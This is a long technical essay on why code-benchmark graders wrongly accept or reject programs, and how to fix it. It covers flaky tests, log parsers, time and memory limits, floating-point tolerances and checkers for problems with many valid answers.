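Google has a tool that automatically quarantines a test when it becomes too flaky, and Micco warns that this could easily hide a real race condition in the code. A benchmark builder can check whether quarantining a test weakens the suite by running known-wrong programs without that test. If more of them now pass, the test was catching errors that the other tests miss, and it should be properly repaired. If it was the only test of the requested change, deleting it leaves nothing to grade, so the whole task must be removed.

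It is easier to keep unstable tests out from the start, but the screening has to look for the right error. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from developers' requests to a coding assistant at Meta. The benchmark needed tests that failed on the old code, but some had failed only because of a timeout, a memory crash or another infrastructure fault. Such a test later passes even when the solver has changed nothing, which is a false acceptance. Jha and colleagues now run each candidate test three times on the old code, treat the first two runs as a warm-up, and keep the test only if the third fails. They also discard it if the log matches a known pattern of temporary trouble. This screening addresses accidental failures before the fix. Finding tests that reject correct code requires repeated runs after the fix, but the team mostly assumes the tests will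 pass there because they had last passed on the current code.

Retrying the reference solution until it passes is risky for a similar reason. Ding and colleagues mention a training pipeline that retries a failed reference run up to ten times. If one pass is enough to admit a task, a task whose reference solution passes only 30% of its runs has a 97% chance of being admitted. They suggest instead choosing a number of runs in advance and excluding any task whose reference solution fails any of them.

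### Rerunning a self-improving agent's archive

The second study by Ding and colleagues examined how much instability had affected a real set of results. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and compares the resulting versions by their scores on SWE-bench tasks. Its creators published the patches and verdicts. Ding and colleagues reran 1,929 of these evaluations, each covering one version's patch for one task. They ran each patch three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one processor, always in a fresh container without internet access, for a total of 11,574 runs.

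Only two evaluations gave mixed verdicts with four processors, both on the same task from Sphinx, a documentation tool. Running with a quarter of a processor changed the majority verdict in those two evaluations and no others. *Large Language Monkeys* had found inconsistent verdicts in 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks, but the results aren't directly comparable. Ding and colleagues counted individual patches rather than tasks, covered only three projects, and would usually have missed a failure that occurs once in a hundred runs.

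The archived verdicts were a bigger source of disagreement. In 23 evaluations, or 1.2%, all six reruns contradicted the archive:

| Project | Evaluations | Archived verdict | Reruns | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astropy | 7 | fail | pass | SWE-bench had since dropped one test from the task's required list |
| Sphinx | 9 | pass | fail | the tests fetch a web page, and the reruns were offline |
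| Django | 7 | fail | pass | not established |

The seven patches for Django, a web framework, passed all 42 reruns on the original machine. When one of the researchers repeated the study on another machine, the same patches failed all 42 reruns, with database errors like those in the archived logs. Reruns on either machine alone would have made the verdict look stable. It isn't certain which verdict is right, but the patches may have been wrongly rejected, since the database errors varied with the machine.

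None of this changed the rankings the researchers checked. The best version of the agent had solved 100 of 200 tasks, against 87 for the runner-up, and the full system remained ahead of two cut-down variants whose best versions had solved 23 of 59 and 14 of 60. At least 13 verdicts would have had to change for the runner-up to catch up with the best version. Only seven changes in the right places would have let the better cut-down variant catch up with the full system. Although 23 verdicts changed, none were for that variant, and the changes to the full system's best version cancelled out. So the rankings held partly because of where the errors happened to fall. The study doesn't show what would happen when scores are closer, or whether different verdicts along the way would have changed how the agent developed.

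### Misread test logs

Even when every test behaves, the script that reads the log can get the result wrong. SWE-bench's parser for Django projects looked for lines ending in "ok" and took the text before it as the name of the test. Some tests, however, print a description on a second line:

```
test_immutable_content_type (admin_inlines.tests.TestInlineAdminForm)
Regression for #9362 ... ok
```

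The original parser recorded "Regression for #9362" as the name of a passing test. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a parser that searches the preceding lines for the real name. The new parser changed the lists of required tests for 54.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 54.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified.

Those percentages don't measure how often verdicts were wrong, and the wrong verdicts that Yu and colleagues report are all false acceptances. With the corrected parser and lists, 64 patches that had passed in Lite turned out to be wrong, as did 79 in Verified. But their experiments started from patches that had passed the original tests, so they couldn't have found a correct patch that the old parser had failed. A correct patch could in principle fail just because it prints an extra warning in the middle of a result line, since a missing test normally counts as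 failed.

A mismatch between the log and the parser can also make every result unreadable. Ding and colleagues ran a newer version of SWE-bench's grader on 6,006 archived logs, and it found no usable results because the logs lacked the markers it requires around the test output. After they added the markers, every verdict matched the old grader's. An error this large is easy to spot, but to catch smaller ones, a builder can compare the number of tests the parser found with the total the test runner prints at the end. Most test runners can also write their results to a structured file, so the parser doesn't have to extract test names from free text.

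### Time limits that belong to the task

A time limit is often a proper part of the task. If a description asks for a program that handles 200,000 numbers in five seconds, a program that needs a minute fails the task even if its answer is right. A limit causes false rejections when passing depends on something the solver was free to choose, such as the programming language, or could not control, such as other jobs on the machine.

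Contest setters commonly choose a limit by timing several correct solutions, along with some that use a method they want to exclude. Suppose the task is to find the two closest numbers in a list. A good solution sorts the list and compares neighbours, while a slow one compares every pair. The times below are invented but realistic:

| Solution | 200,000 numbers | 20,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| C++, sorting | 0.3 s | 0.02 s |
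| Java, sorting | 0.6 s | 0.05 s |
| Python, sorting | 2.4 s | 0.2 s |
| C++, every pair | 20 s | 0.2 s |

With 200,000 numbers, the slowest good solution takes 2.4 seconds. Doubling this to allow for less polished programs gives 4.8 seconds. The method the limit should exclude takes 20 seconds, and halving this to allow for a more polished version gives 10. The setter can therefore choose any limit between 4.8 and 10 seconds, such as five. A setter who had timed only the C++ solution and doubled the result would have chosen 0.6 seconds, which rejects the Python program every time and the Java program when it runs slower than usual.

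With 20,000 numbers, no single limit works, because the good Python program and the bad C++ program take equally long. The setter needs larger inputs or a separate limit for each language. Chambon and colleagues had this problem when they built DMC-Optim. The original contest tests took only 0.088 seconds on average in the final set of problems. Those tests separated fast from slow correct programs clearly enough on at most 3.8% of problems, and new tests with larger inputs raised this to 48.2%.

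They also tried deriving time limits from human submissions. One method takes the fastest human programs for a problem and sets each test's limit to the longest time any of them needed on that test. This deliberately rejects some correct programs, because the aim is to reward speed. They use separate tests for correctness and speed, and a program that times out on a speed test isn't counted as incorrect. A benchmark builder can make the same distinction by reporting "correct but too slow" as a separate verdict.

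### Machine load and memory

A well-chosen time limit can still give the wrong verdict if the measured run times are unreliable. In most training set-ups, it is convenient to run the tests on the machines already doing the training. Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged programs this way and ranked their speed against a fixed list of human solutions. A program's rank moved by 41.2 percentile points on average, enough to move a mid-ranked program into the fastest or slowest tenth. The programs were competing with the model for processor time.

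They tried to correct the local times with a formula fitted to 36,660 pairs of measurements, but its predictions were worse than using the average. They succeeded by running the programs on separate machines, each isolated from the others, though the speed of the whole service still drifted over time. After they corrected for the drift, the correlation between old and new rankings rose from 0.54 to 0.96.

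Variation in running time can change a pass-or-fail verdict only for programs near the time limit. A grader can therefore rerun timed-out programs alone on a quiet machine, with about three times the limit, and record how long they take. If a program now finishes within the official limit, it timed out earlier because of other load on the machine. If it takes slightly longer than the limit, it is borderline, and the setter may want to reconsider the limit. A program that uses up the tripled limit is probably too slow or stuck in a loop.

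Load can also make ordinary tests fail even when the task has no time limit, for example when a test waits a fixed time for background work to finish. *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests* (2023) measured this by running tests 300 times under each of 16 combinations of processor, memory, disk and network resources. It proposes that researchers give tests fewer resources to expose the flaky ones, and that developers give them more to avoid failures in daily use.

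Memory limits matter more for AI agents than for contest programs, because an agent installs software and runs tests while it works. Segato (2026), in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, describes experiments at Anthropic with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out on a computer's command line. Each task comes with a recommended amount of processor power and memory. Anthropic's system had treated the recommendation as a hard limit and killed any container that went over it, even for a moment. The researchers compared six settings while keeping the model and the tasks the same:

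| Resources | Attempts ended by infrastructure errors |
|---|---|
| exactly as recommended | 5.8% |
| three times the recommendation | 2.1% |
| no limit | 0.5% |

Scores were six percentage points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest one. Tripling the resources from the strictest setting removed most of the crashes but did not significantly change the score, since most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit altogether then added almost four points, because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of data-analysis packages, which ran out of memory under the tight limit, although they could have written the mathematics from scratch.

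Only part of the six points reflects faulty grading, because an attempt that fails during installation never produced a program to judge, and a tight memory limit can be a fair part of a task if the description states it. Segato recommends setting the guaranteed memory and the limit at which the system kills the container separately, with enough room between them to absorb brief peaks but not enough to raise the score noticeably. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, that upper limit was about three times the recommended memory. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points.

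Time limits were only one of the problems with Terminal-Bench 2.0. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in the instructions, tests or environment of 28 of its 89 tasks. Repairing the defects raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Segato's method to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0. They now give agents eight hours for each task, which the strongest models rarely or never use up. The benchmark's version numbers also show how a repair affects old results. Everyone has to rerun the tasks if the maintainers change the agent's resources or instructions, but they only need to regrade saved attempts if the tests alone change, for instance because one was too strict.

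## Comparing decimal numbers without demanding exact equality

A program can finish on time, print the same output on every run, and still fail because its last few decimals differ from the stored answer. Computers store numbers in binary, where one tenth is a repeating fraction, just as one third is in decimal. An ordinary Python decimal number keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones, so the stored value of 0.1 is slightly too large. This rounding caused the stray 4 in the earlier sum of 0.1 and 0.2.

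Each step of a calculation rounds again, so the order of the steps matters:

```
(1e16 + 1) - 1e16  =  0.0        # 1e16 means 10^16
(1e16 - 1e16) + 1  =  1.0
```

Near 10^16, the numbers a computer can store are 2 apart, so the first line loses the 1. Most sums lose far less, but long sums lose some accuracy. Programs that split a sum across many processors add the numbers in a different order from a simple loop, and that order sometimes changes between runs. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a benchmark of code for graphics processors (GPUs), estimates that adding a million numbers of 24 binary digits this way gives an expected error of roughly one part in ten thousand.

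A new version of a maths library or a different programming language can also change the last digits. *PerfArena* (2026), which compares programs across languages, lets an image of the Mandelbrot set differ from the reference in up to 16 bytes, because rounding at the edge of the set varies between languages.

Two correct programs may differ only in how many digits they print. Asked for one third, one may print 0.333333 and the other 0.3333333333, and a grader that compares text will reject at least one of them. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier research on contest problems mostly compared outputs character by character.

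### Comparison rules and their defaults

In these rules, *a* is the program's output and *b* is the stored answer:

```
absolute:        |a − b| ≤ atol
relative:        |a − b| ≤ rtol × |b|
either:          |a − b| ≤ max(atol, rtol × |b|)
math.isclose:    |a − b| ≤ max(rel_tol × max(|a|, |b|), abs_tol)
numpy.allclose:  |a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|
```

Contests commonly use the "either" rule, which accepts an answer if its absolute or its relative error is small enough. The last two rules come with Python and with NumPy, its main numerical library. By default, `isclose` sets the relative tolerance to 1e-9 and the absolute one to zero, while `allclose` uses 1e-5 and 1e-8. Each rule gets something wrong:

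| Stored answer | Program's output | Absolute, 1e-6 | `isclose` defaults | `allclose` defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6e-17 (from 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3) | accepts | **rejects** | accepts |
| 1e-9 | 2e-9 | **accepts** | rejects | **accepts** |
| 1e12 | the next number a computer can store | **rejects** | accepts | accepts |
| 100,000 | 100,001 | rejects | rejects | **accepts** |

Any purely relative rule fails on the first row, because no other number is within a small percentage of zero. In the second row, the output is twice the right answer, but `allclose` accepts it because both numbers are so small that the absolute term is much larger than their difference.

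Barker (2015) defends the default absolute tolerance of zero in *PEP 485*, the proposal that added `isclose` to Python. Barker argues that a comparison with zero will fail the first time, prompting the programmer to choose a suitable tolerance, whereas a non-zero default could let wrong results pass unnoticed. This makes sense for developers who watch their own tests, but in a benchmark the failure counts against the solver, and only the builder can change the tolerance. A builder should therefore set both the relative and absolute tolerances explicitly and try the comparison on an answer of zero.

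Whole numbers usually need exact comparison. *POSEIDON* (2026), which builds tasks for scientific agents, tells its reviewers to make sure that a check of an exact count rejects any other integer. But *SpatialBench* (2025), a biology benchmark, accepts any cell count within 50 of 1,374,915, because reasonable analysts may filter the cells in a different order.

One more trap concerns NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid calculation. Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so the first of these lines lets it through:

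```
if abs(a - b) > tol: reject()             # accepts NaN
if not (abs(a - b) <= tol): reject()      # rejects NaN
```

### Choosing a tolerance

The procedure has three steps:

1. Work out the largest error that a legitimate method can make, including any rounding when it prints the answer.
2. Find the nearest plausible wrong answer.
3. Set the tolerance between the two, well away from both.

A task might ask for the sample variance of 1,000 temperatures, recorded in tenths of a degree, to at least six significant digits. The variance measures how spread out the values are. The usual method subtracts the mean from each value, squares the differences, adds them up and divides by 999, one less than the number of values. A shortcut adds up the squares of the values, subtracts 1,000 times the squared mean and then divides by 999.

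If the mean is about 20 and the variance about 25, the shortcut subtracts 400,000 from 425,000 and loses some accuracy. A standard bound, which Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, gives for sums of products, shows how much:

```
rounding error of a sum  ≤  about n × u × (sum of the terms' absolute values)
                         =  1,000 × 1.1e-16 × 425,000  ≈  5e-8
```

Here *n* is the number of terms and *u* is the largest relative error of a single rounding. Adding the error in the mean roughly triples this, to about 1.4e-7. Compared with the remaining 25,000, that is a relative error of 6e-12. Printing only six digits costs much more:

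| Source of difference | Relative size |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, even with the shortcut | up to 0.000000000006 |
| Printing six significant digits | up to 0.000005 |
| **Chosen tolerance** | **0.0001** |
| Dividing by 1,000 instead of 999 | 0.001 |

The chosen tolerance is 20 times the largest legitimate error and a tenth of the nearest wrong one. It still needs an absolute term, because the variance is zero if all the temperatures are equal, and the shortcut may then print something like 1e-10. The smallest variance above zero occurs when one temperature differs from the rest by a tenth of a degree. It is about 1e-5, and dividing by 1,000 instead of 999 changes it by 1e-8. An absolute tolerance of 1e-9 fits between 1e-10 and 1e-8:

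```
math.isclose(output, expected, rel_tol=1e-4, abs_tol=1e-9)
```

The builder should then run both correct methods and the faulty one through the grader. Adding a shorter list makes the error easier to catch, because with five temperatures, dividing by five instead of four gives an answer 20% too low.

### When no tolerance works

Now give the same task 1,000 clock readings, in seconds since 1970, that scatter by about a microsecond. These readings are around 1.7 billion, where ordinary Python numbers are 0.24 microseconds apart. Merely reading the input shifts each value by up to 0.12 microseconds, which typically changes the variance by around half a percent. A program that does its arithmetic in exact decimals but wrongly divides by 1,000 is off by only 0.1%. Any tolerance loose enough for the correct program with ordinary numbers also accepts the wrong program. (The absolute tolerance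 from the temperature task would be useless here. The variance is about 1e-12, so a program that always prints zero would pass.)

The task has to change. The builder could supply the readings as whole nanoseconds since the first one, which ordinary numbers store exactly. Or the builder could state the required accuracy in the description and warn that ordinary numbers won't achieve it.

A problem like this is called ill-conditioned, which means that a tiny relative change in the input causes a much larger one in the answer. The condition number measures how many times larger. To find such inputs, a builder can rerun the reference solution with far more digits and see where the answers diverge. *Mixing Condition Numbers and Oracles for Accurate Floating-point Debugging* (2025) did this with up to 10,000 binary digits to test a tool that predicts rounding errors. On one formula, the tool flagged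 exactly the 117 of 256 inputs that had large errors, though it raised false alarms on other formulas. The rerun must start from the original text of the input, because starting from numbers the computer has already rounded would miss the problem with the clock readings.

Tolerance also doesn't help when the output is a decision. *PROBE* (2026), a code-generation benchmark, describes a program that compared square roots to choose between two options and failed a test where the numbers were enormous and the two sides almost equal. If the description allows such inputs, the rejection is correct, because the program chose the wrong option. But if the reference solution uses the same arithmetic, the stored answer may be wrong too, so the builder should check it with exact arithmetic.

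### Random and learned outputs

Some correct programs give a different answer each time they run, for instance because they train a small model. Their tests usually compare a score with a fixed bound, and the choice of bound determines how likely a correct program is to fail.

For a simple case, consider a program that estimates π by scattering random points over a square and counting how many fall inside a circle. With 10,000 points, the standard error, a measure of the typical error due to chance, is 0.016. The normal distribution then gives the chance that a correct program misses a given tolerance:

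| Random points | Tolerance | Correct program fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 6.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | about one time in a billion |

Using more points allows a tighter tolerance and fewer false rejections, at the price of a longer run.

For most learning algorithms, no formula gives the spread of results, so it has to be estimated from repeated runs. In *FLEX*, Dutta, Shi and Misailovic (2021) examined a test that required the distance between two distributions to stay below 0.1. It failed in 17 of 500 runs of the same code. They fitted a curve to the largest distances in 100 runs and raised the bound to 0.2, which a correct run should exceed about once in a thousand runs. A million further samples were consistent with this estimate. The largest distance they had observed was about 0.15, but a bound set there would not have allowed for larger values in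 later runs.

Developers can also make a bound too loose to catch bugs. In *FASER*, Xia, Dutta and colleagues planted bugs in machine-learning projects and looked for bounds that would catch more of them. They could tighten the bounds in 23 of 87 tests while keeping each test's chance of passing on correct code above 99%. In one test, the bound went from 0.5 to 0.29. A 1% failure rate may suit a developer who can rerun a test, but a grader that runs forty tests, each with that failure rate, would reject about a third of correct programs.

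Both methods measure how much the results of one existing implementation vary. Results from a different valid algorithm may vary more, so whoever builds the grader should collect samples from several algorithms.

Fixing the random seed avoids the calculation but can tie the test to one implementation. *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications* (Dutta, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a test in the PySyft project that trained a small network and checked that its error went down. The test was flaky, so the developers fixed the seed and required the final error to equal 0.18085284531116486.

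### What code benchmarks do

*DS-1000* (2022), a benchmark of data-science problems, warned that exact comparison rejects correct programs. HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, includes one that asks for the fractional part of a number. For 1.33, the obvious program returns 0.33000000000000007 rather than 0.33. According to *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (2026), the EvalPlus grader for these tasks uses the tolerance a task declares. If a task declares none and its answer is a single decimal number, the grader uses 1e-6. *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (2024) also allows an absolute difference of 1e-6, and adds custom checks for problems where this isn't enough.

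Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* that the evaluator for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, compares decimal numbers exactly. They replaced it with one that tries six or seven comparison methods in turn, including `allclose`, and report that this improved evaluation accuracy by about 25% and made training more effective. Part of the improvement may not be real, because they treat higher scores as a sign of better grading, and a looser grader raises scores whether or not the extra programs it accepts are correct. With its default settings, `allclose` would accept 100,001 for 100,000. Running known-wrong programs through both evaluators would show how much of the gain came from removing false rejections.

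### Low-precision code for graphics processors

Choosing a tolerance is hardest for GPU kernels, small routines that each carry out one operation on a GPU. They often store numbers in as few as eight bits to save time and memory. Shi tested 13 kernels from the libraries Liger-Kernel, Unsloth and vLLM. The default tolerances of PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, rejected 24% of correct runs for Liger-Kernel and every correct run for vLLM.

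Often the reference was less accurate than the kernel. In one case, the true value was about 0.00146491 and the kernel returned 0.00146484, but PyTorch's low-precision reference gave 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. Calculating the reference at higher precision removes this cause of false rejection.

Other tests were far too loose. One vLLM test allowed absolute and relative errors of 0.5 and missed a bug that corrupted the output, and a Liger-Kernel test has an absolute tolerance of 10,000. In the histories of 11 libraries, Shi found that changes loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them.

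Careful tuning doesn't solve the problem either. Shi tried 400 tuned settings on Liger-Kernel with 53 planted bugs. Settings that rejected at most 1% of correct runs in every group of inputs caught at most 31 of the bugs. Any setting that caught 50 rejected at least 12% of correct runs on the main inputs. A single tolerance has to cover both easy and hard inputs, and for one kernel the hardest inputs needed a tolerance 20 times as large as the easiest.

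Shi's alternative calculates a separate bound for each number in the output, based on the input and the precision the kernel may use at each step. It caught 50 of the 53 bugs and rejected none of 33,960 correct runs across the three libraries, though those runs shared inputs and so aren't independent controls. Someone has to specify the permitted precision for every kernel, and a check typically takes about 80 times as long as the kernel itself, though still only milliseconds.

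A better tolerance won't catch a bug that the test inputs never trigger. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted bugs in nine kernels, and all nine passed a typical benchmark check that uses one input size. A check that varied the sizes and set a tolerance for each operation caught all nine and still passed 15 correct kernels. One bug showed up in 13 of 30 random cases but in none of ten cases with regular sizes. But the result for correct kernels may not hold for other inputs. When Shi tested a related method of Sarkar's, which sets tolerances from the errors of earlier correct runs, it rejected between 31% and 41% of later correct runs.

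Some checks need no tolerance, such as looking for NaN or trying unusual input sizes. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) argues that these would close most of the gap left by standard tests. However, one of the checks it recommends, for repeatable output, can reject correct code. *AutoKernel* (2026) requires three runs to match bit for bit, which catches race conditions but also fails a correct kernel that adds numbers in a varying order. Such a check is fair only if the description asks for identical results.

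### An audit of mathematical answer checkers

Programs that check mathematical answers face a similar problem, and an audit of them shows how much the comparison rule matters. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, such as by adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced. Every rewrite was correct by construction, so the audit could test the programs on many known-correct answers without human labelling.

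Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of the four used the same library but disagreed on 49.9% of the cases. For one of these two, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Xin notes that the figures don't measure how often real answers fail, because models don't produce all these variations equally often.

A third configuration gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, but it never rejected one it could read. Its relative tolerance was 0.0001, so when Xin gave it wrong answers that were off by one, it rejected all of them for reference answers below 10,000 and accepted all of them for reference answers of 10,000 or more.

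The same method works on a code grader's comparison rule. A builder can rewrite a stored answer of 0.5 as 0.50, .5 and 5e-1, add a blank line at the end, and see which versions pass. The task description determines which should. The builder can then try slightly wrong answers of different sizes, including some close to zero and others above 100,000.

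## Problems with many valid answers and the checkers they need

A tolerance helps when every correct answer lies close to the stored one, but many tasks have correct answers that look nothing alike. Suppose a program has to put four jobs, A, B, C and D, in order, and the only rule is that A comes before D. There are 24 ways to arrange four jobs, and A precedes D in half of them:

```
ABCD  ABDC  ACBD  ACDB  ADBC  ADCB
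BACD  BADC  BCAD  CABD  CADB  CBAD
```

A test that stores ABCD as its only answer rejects the other 11 valid orders. Ordinary textbook code can fail this way. If a program keeps a list of the jobs that are free to start and always takes the oldest entry, it prints ABCD. If it always takes the newest entry, it prints CBAD and fails on every rerun.

Storing every valid answer works only for tiny inputs. Wang and colleagues point out that *n* jobs can have up to *n*! valid orders, or about 2.4 billion billion for 20 jobs.

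The same thing happens in several kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Example | Why correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Any optimal path | print a shortest route between two towns | two routes can be equally short |
| Any valid construction | place two perpendicular line segments of a given minimum length inside a rectangle | many pairs fit |
| Unordered sets | print all the divisors of 12 | the description leaves the order open |
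| Ties | print the most frequent word in a text | two words can be equally frequent |
| Interactive tasks | find a hidden number by asking questions | each strategy asks different questions |

Contest problems with many valid answers usually include a sentence such as "print any of them". Ties are easier to miss because the problem's author may not have noticed that they can occur.

### Four remedies

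The easiest fix is often to restate the task so that only one answer is right. For example, adding "If several words are equally frequent, print the alphabetically first" settles ties, so exact comparison works. When the answer is a path or a construction, restating can change the task itself. Finding the alphabetically first shortest route may be harder than finding any shortest route, while asking only for the length no longer tests whether the program can find the route. Old submissions also can no longer serve as positive controls, because they were written for the earlier version.

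The grader can also normalise the output by converting both answers to a standard form before comparing them. Sorting both lists works for the divisors of 12, but not for the job problem, where the order is the answer. The conversion must also preserve any difference that makes an answer wrong. If the grader turns each list into a set, duplicates disappear, and a program that prints 12 twice will pass.

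A checker can accept every valid answer without changing the task. But someone has to write one for each problem, and a bug in it can make it reject correct answers or accept wrong ones.

Finally, the builder can drop the problem. This takes no work and is sensible when nobody can write a reliable checker, but doing it routinely removes entire kinds of task from the dataset.

### A checker for the job order

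The checker for the job problem is short:

```
jobs, rules = read(input)
order = read(program's output)

if length(order) ≠ number of jobs:      reject
if order contains an unknown job:       reject
if order contains any job twice:        reject
for each rule "x before y":
    if position(x) > position(y):       reject
accept
```

Each line of the checker catches a particular kind of wrong output, without using a stored answer. Without the line that checks for repeated jobs, for example, the checker would accept ABBD, which has the right length, contains only known jobs and puts A before D, but leaves out C.

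Contradictory rules make checking harder. If the input contains both "A before D" and "D before A", the problem description may require the program to print "impossible". The checker can confirm an order by reading it, but it can't confirm "impossible" that way, so it needs the judges' answer to determine whether an order exists.

### When the answer must also be the best

An optimisation problem needs two checks, because the answer has to be both valid and as good as possible. Zlobober works through an example in the documentation for testlib, the library that the contest site Codeforces provides for writing checkers. The task is to find the path of greatest total weight between two points in a network, without visiting any point twice. In the sample, the path must go from point 1 to point 4:

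```
link:     1–2   2–4   1–4   1–3   3–4
weight:    4     2     4     5     3
```

The best path is 1, 3, 4, with a total of 8. Now suppose the judges' own program had a bug and stored the path 1, 2, 4, with a total of 6. A checker that only tests whether the totals are equal would reject the better answer. Zlobober presents this as a common mistake and recommends a design along these lines:

```
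function total(path):
    if path does not run from start to finish:          invalid
    if path visits a point twice:                       invalid
    if two consecutive points have no link:             invalid
    return sum of the links' weights

best  = total(judges' path)         # if invalid: ALARM
found = total(program's path)       # if invalid: reject

if found < best:    reject
if found = best:    accept
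if found > best:    ALARM
```

The same function examines both paths, so the checker also tests the judges' answer. It adds up the weights itself instead of relying on a total the program printed.

An alarm means either that the judges missed the best answer or that the checker accepted an invalid path. In a contest, the jury investigates, but a training run has no jury. If the script gives a reward of 0 for anything other than "accept", a program that finds a better answer than the judges did will get 0. It is safer to leave the attempt unscored and set the task aside until someone has looked at it.

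### Conventions from programming contests

A testlib checker receives the input, the program's output and the judges' answer as separate files. Besides "ok" and "wrong answer", it can return "fail", which covers both internal checker errors and the alarm above.

The contest platform Kattis makes the same distinction with exit codes. Its *Problem Package Format* requires a checker to exit with code 42 for a correct output and 43 for a wrong one. Any other code means that the checker itself malfunctioned, and the system must report this to the contest staff. Even 0 counts as a malfunction, although programs normally use it to signal success. The format uses these unusual numbers because a crashing program also returns a code. A checker written in Java returns 1 when it crashes, so if 1 meant "wrong answer", every crash would become a false rejection. Home-made graders that treat any code other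 than 0 as a failed test have this problem.

When a problem doesn't have its own checker, Kattis splits both outputs into words and numbers and compares them one by one. By default, it ignores differences in capitalization and the amount of white space. Every problem package must contain at least one correct solution, and there are separate folders for solutions that should give wrong answers, run too slowly or crash. Because these solutions are stored with the problem, anyone who changes the checker can rerun them as controls.

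Checkers also have to handle invalid output. Zlobober describes one that reads the length of a list without testing its range. It treats a length of −5 the same as 0, so it may accept the output. If the checker uses a printed number to look something up in a table, a value of −42 can crash it. Stating the permitted range every time the checker reads a number prevents both problems.

### Interactive tasks

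In an interactive task, the program receives some of its input in reply to its output. For example, it may have to find a hidden number between 1 and 100 in seven guesses, receiving "higher" or "lower" after each wrong guess. A correct program can start with any guess from 37 to 64, because that leaves at most 63 numbers on either side, and six more guesses are always enough to find the hidden number among them. A stored conversation that starts with 50 has no reply for a program that starts with 40.

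The grader therefore needs an interactor, a program that answers the solver's queries. The *Judging Notes* for the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) warn that the judge's program may adapt to the contestant's earlier output in order to expose errors. In the guessing game, the interactor need not choose a number at the start. It can always give the reply that leaves more numbers possible. A program that guesses 1, 2, 3 and so on would pass if the hidden number were 5, but it fails against this interactor. At least one number must remain consistent with all the replies, or no program can win. The notes also say that the judge's program's running time doesn't count towards the contestant's limit, so a slow interactor shouldn't make a correct program time out.

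### Testing a checker from both sides

The four-job problem has only 24 possible arrangements, so its author can run the checker on all of them and confirm that it accepts the 12 valid ones and rejects the rest. The author can then add tests for an empty output, a list of three jobs and an unknown name. For larger problems, the author has to look for difficult cases.

*CodeHacker* has a language model do this in two ways. In a "deception attack", the model writes a wrong output that resembles a valid one, which the checker should reject. In a "rejection attack", it writes a valid but unusual output, which the checker should accept. If the checker misclassifies either output, the system uses that output to correct the checker.

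In a rejection attack, the model may be wrong about which answers are valid, and changing the checker to match its mistake would make the checker accept wrong answers. *CodeHacker* therefore limits these attacks to very small inputs, makes the model derive the answer step by step and has a different model review the result.

People had to write or repair the checker, or the program that validates inputs, in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly for hard problems. They also reviewed every checker and validator that the process had changed. Some outputs are difficult to verify. Checking an answer may involve deciding whether two networks have the same structure, or finding where shapes intersect with very high precision.

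### How many problems need a checker

Estimates of the share of contest problems with more than one valid answer range from a tenth to almost a third. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* compared the outputs of correct human solutions and counted a problem if, on at least one test, they gave five or more different outputs, or if at least two outputs each came from more than one solution. About a quarter of its validation problems qualified. Wang and colleagues give the same share for Codeforces, and *CodeElo*, a benchmark that rates models on the scale used for human contestants, reports a higher one. The share is lower in two smaller collections. One is the set of 2026 USA Computing Olympiad problems that Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared in *Beyond the Verdict*. The other is ICPC-Eval, a benchmark drawn from 11 ICPC contests and described in *CP-Agent* (2026).

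| Collection | Problems needing a special checker |
|---|---|
| AlphaCode's validation problems | about 25% |
| Codeforces | about 25% |
| *CodeElo* (2025) | 30 of 100 chosen at random |
| USA Computing Olympiad 2026 | 6 of 39 (15%) |
| ICPC-Eval | 12 of 118 (10%) |

*CodeElo*'s 30% comes from a sample of 100, so the true share could be anywhere from about 22% to 40%, which is consistent with the estimates of a quarter. The counts also aren't strictly comparable, since ICPC-Eval's 12 include problems that need a checker only because of decimal numbers, whereas Deng and colleagues counted only problems with several valid outputs.

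Looking for disagreements helps find such problems, but it doesn't produce a full list of valid answers. AlphaCode's developers considered accepting any output that some human solution had printed. This reduced false rejections but greatly increased false acceptances. It would also still reject valid answers that no human solution had printed, and such answers are likely when a problem has billions of valid ones.

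Some datasets keep only the inputs on which known solutions agree. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) runs each generated input through several reference solutions and discards it unless a large share of them give consistent outputs. Chambon and colleagues' requirement that human solutions agree has a similar effect. Such filters remove many inputs with several valid answers, but not all. If nine out of ten reference programs for the job problem take the oldest free job first and print ABCD, the filter keeps the input, and a program that prints CBAD fails even though its answer is valid. The filter is also more likely to keep inputs that allow only one answer, such as a chain of rules that forces A, B, C, D, and these are a weak test of how a program handles a choice between valid answers.

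*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) takes training problems from CodeContests and states that all correct submissions give identical outputs. This is bound to look true when exact comparison decides which submissions are correct. The same circularity can spoil a sample of positive controls.

### Checkers written by language models

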